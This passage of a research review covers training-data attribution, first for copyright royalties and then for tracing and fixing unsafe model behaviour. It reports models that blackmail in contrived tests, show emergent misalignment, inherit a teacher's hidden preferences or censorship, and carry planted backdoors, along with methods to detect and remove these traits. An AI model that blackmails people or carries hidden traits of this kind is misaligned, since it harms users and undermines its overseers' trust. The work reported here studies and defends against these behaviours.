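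Similarity search takes less compute and doesn't need access to the model. *Exploring Musical Roots* (2024) compared two kinds of audio summary on the 5 million clips used to train VampNet, a music generator, and checked the matches with a listening study. Similarity search can find clips that sound alike, which is useful evidence of copying. But royalties based on it would often go to the wrong artist if attribution decay is as strong in music as in images, which nobody seems to have tested.

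### What copyright law asks

An influence score answers few of the questions that decide a copyright case:

| Legal question | What usually decides it | What an influence score adds |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer copy the work for training? | Records of the training data | Nothing, since the score assumes it |
| Was that copying lawful? | Licences, exceptions such as fair use, how the developer got the work | Very little |
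| Does the output infringe? | Whether it copies protected expression | Possible evidence of copying, but not of similarity |
| How much does the developer owe? | A contract, a statute or the harm done | A formula, if the parties agree to use one |

Copyright protects how a work expresses an idea, not the idea itself or a general style, so a song can strongly influence an output without infringement. Han and colleagues try to bring influence scores closer to infringement by scoring musical aspects separately, but a court would still have to decide which aspects the law protects. In *AI Music Attribution Is Not Copyright Clearance*, the musicologist Brian McBrearty (2026) calls paying artists by influence score nonsensical as copyright law, but he accepts that this may not matter if the industry adopts the practice anyway.

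Dai and Gifford suggest that developers might cite attribution decay to deny that they had access to a work, which a plaintiff normally has to show. Dai acknowledged the irony of this argument in an interview with Yavuz (2026), *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*: "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is." The defense seems weak, because the work was in the training set and the copy made for training exists whatever the model later generates. In the same interview, Dai noted that a model trained without David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* might still imitate it after seeing parodies and other traces of it, but copying from a copy can also infringe.

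Courts have so far based their decisions on whether works were copied, not on how much they influenced a model's output. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in song lyrics its models had memorized. The same month, London's High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store the images it learned from. All three are first-instance rulings.

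### How money changes hands

After the *Bartz* ruling, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books before legal fees. Payment depends on whether a book is on the list of pirated works, so nobody had to estimate which books had influenced the model. A flat rate like this is easy to audit, but it pays the same for a book that heavily influenced the model as for one that had no effect.

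In music, Universal settled with the AI company Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with its competitor Suno a month later. The companies announced plans for licensed services but did not publish a formula for artists' shares. STIM, a Swedish organization that collects royalties for songwriters, had already introduced a licence in September 2025 that requires AI companies to use attribution software. Such a licence can tie payments to attribution scores without showing that the scores correctly measure how much each song influenced the output.

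A study by the collecting societies GEMA and SACEM identified demands for transparency and consent as well as a fair share of AI revenue, according to the law firm Venable (2026). Venable also cites another study, which projected that 24% of music creators' revenue could be at risk by 2028, but cautions against treating this as a definite forecast. AI developers have argued in US courts that training is fair use, which would mean they owe nothing for it. Gifford, in MIT's press release *When AI art has no author* (WebWire, 2026), says that untraceable outputs raise questions about fair use and how to compensate authors.

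Tracing is much easier when a system uses works while generating output. Hardinges and Bejan (2026), in *Attribution in the Age of AI*, an essay for Creative Commons, argue that credit need not be lost, because chatbots that retrieve documents can link their claims to those documents. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* describes a similar approach for music, in which a service records the tracks it uses for each generation. The service could then pay for each use, much as a radio station pays for the songs it plays. The record would be exact for those tracks but would omit all the music used to train the model.

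## Can attribution explain and fix unsafe model behavior?

Repairing a model requires less precise attribution than dividing royalties does. Developers would find the training examples that cause a bad behavior, remove or change them, and retrain the model. To show that attribution helped, they would need to reduce the behavior more than removing the same amount of random data does, while preserving the model's other abilities.

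Finding the training data that caused an unsafe behavior is hardest when the data doesn't resemble the behavior. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on bad conduct in one narrow area, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas too. A search for training text similar to the bad answer could easily miss the insecure code.

### Penalizing toxic text

Toxic language is an easier target because it's usually visible in the training text. Even so, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) found in *IF-GUIDE* that removing the most influential documents worked poorly. They trained a Pythia model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, used EK-FAC to score each document's average influence on a set of toxic passages, then removed the top-scoring documents and retrained from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half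 lowered it by 33% but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by 21%.

One problem was that the top documents were full of common tokens, such as punctuation and "the", which influence almost any text. Another was that a long document may contain only a few toxic words. IF-Guide therefore scores every token separately and subtracts its influence on harmless text:

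$$s_{ij}=(\bar g_{\text{toxic}}-\bar g_{\text{harmless}})^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_{ij}$$

The two ḡ terms are the average gradients of the loss on toxic and harmless passages, and ℓᵢⱼ is the loss on token j of document i. Suppose a comma scores 5 for toxic text and 4.9 for harmless text, while an insult scores 2 and 0.1. The comma ranks first on the toxic score alone, but subtracting the harmless score leaves 0.1 for the comma and 1.9 for the insult, so the insult ranks first.

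Simply taking the highest-scoring tokens still worked poorly. IF-Guide considers only tokens in the top 1%, starts with documents that contain many of them, and includes the token on either side of each. It stops when it has selected 2% of the data. Training then uses a modified loss, in which T is the set of selected tokens and pⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j:

$$-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p_j+\lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p_j$$

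Deleting a token only stops the model from learning it. The second term goes further and trains the model to make the selected tokens less likely. The table shows results for a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, which wrote 25 continuations of each prompt:

| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.1% | 18.7 |
| Removing documents with banned words | 44.8% | 18.5 |
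| Fine-tuning on human preferences (DPO) | 43.3% | 19.1 |
| Removing documents flagged by a toxicity classifier | 35.7% | 18.6 |
| Steering word choice with a second model (RAD) | 13.8% | not reported |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.2 |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity most, but it raised perplexity by 19%, and by 29% for a Llama model of about the same size. When Coalson and colleagues instead applied the penalty in further training of finished models, toxicity fell by a similar amount and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. Scores from the smallest model also worked for larger ones. Together with other speedups, this cut the time to score a billion tokens on one GPU from 145 hours to 7.5.

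This comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the influence scores, because the filters removed text while IF-Guide penalized it. Penalizing the tokens that a toxicity classifier flags would be a fairer control. Some evidence suggests that the method affects more than obvious insults. The share of prompts for which a classifier for implicit toxicity, such as stereotyping, flagged a continuation from the same model fell from 56.3% to 23.0%.

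### Explaining a concept instead of an answer

Many unsafe behaviors have no characteristic words, and a single bad answer contains much unrelated text. In an example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a model recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to groups of training text about legal terms, tax relief and food.

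Concept Influence changes the measurement. It uses a direction v in the model's internal representation that stands for a concept such as "evil", found for example with a linear classifier. The measurement is how far the representation a(x) of a text points in that direction:

$$f(\theta)=v^\top a(x;\theta)$$

The rest of the influence formula stays the same. For the revenge answer, the modified formula pointed to text about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, most of it from the harmful half of the training data.

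Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in math problems. They ranked the examples, removed the top ones, retrained, and had another model rate the answers for evil from 0 to 100. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The rankings could also be used to make the model worse. Training on only the most influential part of the insecure-code data gave an evil score of about 10, compared with about 1 for training on all of it.

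The method takes as long as ordinary influence functions, so the researchers derived two cheaper scores. They replaced the inverse Hessian and another matrix in the formula with the identity, then replaced the remaining gradient with a difference between representations. For a prompt x with training reply y, where y′ is the reply the model would give before fine-tuning, the scores are

$$\text{Projection Difference}=v^\top\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big],\qquad \text{Vector Filter}=v^\top a(x,y)$$

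These simplifications are drastic, but they save a lot of computation. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with Projection Difference and 57 with Vector Filter. Vector Filter is fastest because it doesn't need the model's own reply, but without that comparison it can flag text that would teach the model nothing new. For example, if a training reply scores 8 and the model's own reply scores 7.5, Vector Filter gives 8 while Projection Difference gives 0.5.

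Both shortcuts worked well when the bad training data resembled the behavior, as extreme opinions do. They were unreliable on the math mistakes, which makes sense because a wrong sum doesn't look evil. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find these examples. Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend the gradient methods when the training data and the behavior are very different.

They also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a Qwen model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. This is a useful result for such a simple method, although all three evil scores are very low on a scale of 100.

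### When removal works no better than chance

The successes above mostly involve bad examples that researchers had planted or that were easy to recognize. Results on ordinary fine-tuning data are less encouraging. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that removing examples with high influence scores often does little more than removing random ones.

In one such test, from July 2026, researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 examples. They studied behaviors that seemed to appear during fine-tuning, such as telling users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of an issue, using bold text and refusing requests. They scored every example with EK-FAC, a linear classifier, a comparison of internal representations, and a language model that judged each example. The comparison of representations drew on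 Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, which matches changes in behavior to training examples by cosine similarity. For each method, the researchers removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples and retrained the model. Except for refusal, this was generally no better than removing random examples.

The same methods could find a planted cause. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and used each method to remove half of the data:

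| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Comparison of representations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Linear classifier | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC barely beat random removal, although it found 71% of the risky examples. Comparing representations found slightly fewer but halved the rate of misaligned answers, so the number of planted examples a method finds does not fully predict its effect. The judge did best, probably because the bad advice was obvious to a reader.

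Two further experiments help explain the failures. When the researchers fine-tuned only on coding problems, or only on reasoning problems, most of the behaviors still appeared. They also cut off a fine-tuned model's replies just before a behavior and had the original model continue them. The original model often produced the behavior too. The main exceptions were refusal and validating feelings. Earlier training had included many instructions and worked solutions, so fine-tuning may mostly have switched the model into acting like an assistant. In that case, no small group of fine-tuning examples taught these behaviors, so attribution would have had little to find.

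Refusal seems to have had a more specific source. Adding the top-ranked quarter of examples to the coding data brought it back.

Readers questioned how widely the results apply. One called the study's title misleading, and the researchers agreed that their work provides no evidence about filtering pretraining data. The bold-text result is also uncertain. In the original experiment, removing bold formatting from the training data did not reduce the share of answers that used it. In a quick replication, one reader found that removing it from the right examples did reduce its use, and that the model used bold text far more often before fine-tuning than the researchers had measured. The reader cautioned that the replication might differ from the original in subtle ways.

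### Traits inherited from another model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example replies. Developers often use replies written by another model, called the teacher, and the new model can inherit the teacher's unwanted traits. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) examines three traits of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT. The model expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Filtering out training replies that show such traits often works surprisingly poorly.

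To find the source, the researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training data and changed only who had written the replies. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with Olmo's original replies, which came from other companies' models. Distress fell when the prompts changed and depended little on the teacher. These results bear on seven possible explanations:

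| Why a trait might survive filtering | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The filter misses mild examples of the trait | Still possible |
| The trait passes through unrelated text between models with the same starting parameters | Unlikely, because teacher and student started from different parameters |
| The model learns that it is Gemini and adopts what pretraining taught it about Gemini | Simple versions are unlikely, because the three traits behaved differently |
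| The remaining replies imply a kind of assistant that would have the trait | Still possible |
| The prompts don't cover the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Possible for distress |
| Certain prompts cause the trait, even with good replies | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, because changing only the replies removed them |
| Pretraining fixed the trait permanently | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, for the same reason |

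The second explanation, known as subliminal learning, would be especially hard to filter out, because the text that carries the trait may have no visible connection to it. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that attribution cannot reliably filter it out.

Google DeepMind removed the date confusion by using Olmo's replies for the roughly 7% of prompts whose replies mentioned a date, and Gemini's replies for the rest. Doing the same for the roughly 5% of prompts whose replies involved roleplay removed the blackmail. But dropping these prompts altogether had almost no effect.

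Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, largely replicated this with models that anyone can download. The teacher was Gemma 4, which blackmails almost every time in one version of the test, and the student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Roleplay prompts made up 4.2% of the 20,000 prompts:

| Student's training | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's replies | 25.8% |
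| Gemma's replies, without the roleplay prompts | 26.2% |
| Gemma's replies, with Qwen's replies to the roleplay prompts | 8.7% |

Distress also survived filtering. An older Gemma model (the teacher) passed it on to a Qwen model (the student) even after Conmy removed every reply that a judge rated at least 1 out of 10 for negative emotion. Several rounds of judging removed twice as many replies but lowered the student's average score only from 0.68 to 0.63. Removing replies that mentioned Gemma or Google stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma but left its distress unchanged. This is further evidence against the idea that the student merely imitates what it has learned about its teacher.

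A third experiment used a Qwen model that often denies facts the Chinese government censors. A Llama model trained on its replies denied about 35% of such facts, compared with 1% before training, even though a filter had removed the only 4 of the 20,000 replies it flagged as related to China. Adding to the training data 660 questions about China with honest answers reduced the rate to about 5%.

### Why replacing can work when removing fails

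A mean of ten numbers illustrates the difference between removing training examples and replacing them. Let 1 stand for a reply from a teacher with the trait and 0 for a reply from a teacher without it. If all ten numbers are 1, removing four leaves the mean at 1, while replacing those four with 0 lowers it to 0.6. The influence formula predicts no effect from removing an original number, because the mean already fits that number and its gradient is therefore zero. The replacements have nonzero gradients, so they move the mean.

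Luo and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. Using EK-FAC, they ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They then removed 2.5% of the examples, doubled their weight, or kept their prompts and rewrote the replies. On four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, removal and reweighting had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the replies as refusals consistently made the models decline more often, and it worked much better on influential examples than on random ones.

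They repeated the experiment with refusal of harmful requests, using an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Higher scores are better in every column, and the last column tests whether the model still answers harmless requests that look harmful:

| Change to the training data | Disguised harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Harmless requests (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
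| None | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Remove the examples predicted to weaken refusal most | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.516 |
| Double the weight of those predicted to strengthen it most | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Rewrite random examples as refusals | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewrite those predicted to strengthen refusal most | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |

Rewriting influential examples made the model safer, but its score on harmless requests fell by half. That loss would be too large for most purposes. Luo and colleagues suspect that their queries described refusal too broadly. The method can also weaken refusal if the new replies comply with harmful requests.

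The influence scores did not reliably predict the effects of removing or reweighting examples, but they did identify prompts where a different reply would have a large effect, a use the formula doesn't cover. Many of these prompts were unanswerable questions, such as a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. Choosing examples by how strongly the model's internal representation signaled an unanswerable question worked less well for strengthening the behavior, probably because many of the replies in those examples already declined to answer.

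### Narrow and diffuse causes

Removal works best when a specific set of examples teaches the behavior and the rest of the data doesn't. The risky financial advice was such a set, as are the planted examples in a backdoor attack. Even then, group effects mean that a method has to find nearly all of the bad examples, because the ones that remain can be enough to teach the behavior.

Removing examples can't fix a behavior that almost any large part of the training data can produce, however accurate the attribution scores are. Google DeepMind gives this as a reason that attribution is poorly suited to such behaviors. Even a method as accurate as MAGIC could only correctly predict that removing a small group of examples would change little. Before computing any scores, developers can check for this problem by training on a part of the data that seems unrelated to the behavior. If the behavior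 still appears, they probably need to replace replies in the training data or add better ones.

The usefulness of attribution also depends on whether developers know what they are looking for. IF-Guide needs examples of toxic text, and Concept Influence usually needs a direction that represents the trait. The swaps that reduced blackmail depended on a guess that roleplay was involved, which Conmy says was not obvious at first. Kowal and colleagues had some success without such a guess. They planted a backdoor in a tiny model with 33 million parameters and looked for internal features that had appeared during that training. Attribution to those features ranked the planted examples with an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.946, where 1 is perfect.

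A harder test is Phantom Transfer, a set of training data from a teacher model with a hidden preference, for example for Catholicism. The preference reportedly passes to the student model even after every example that seems to express it is removed. It is disputed whether the signal is invisible. Conmy cites work suggesting that the filters miss ordinary associations, such as the link between London and rain.

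*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) uses the poisoned data together with a clean version from another teacher. It reports that its method, GradDiff, can identify the hidden trait without being given a description of it. The paper also notes that simple methods such as a language-model judge can work well when a behavior is obvious from the documents, but that the task becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the data. Developers investigating a real model usually have no clean version of the data for comparison.
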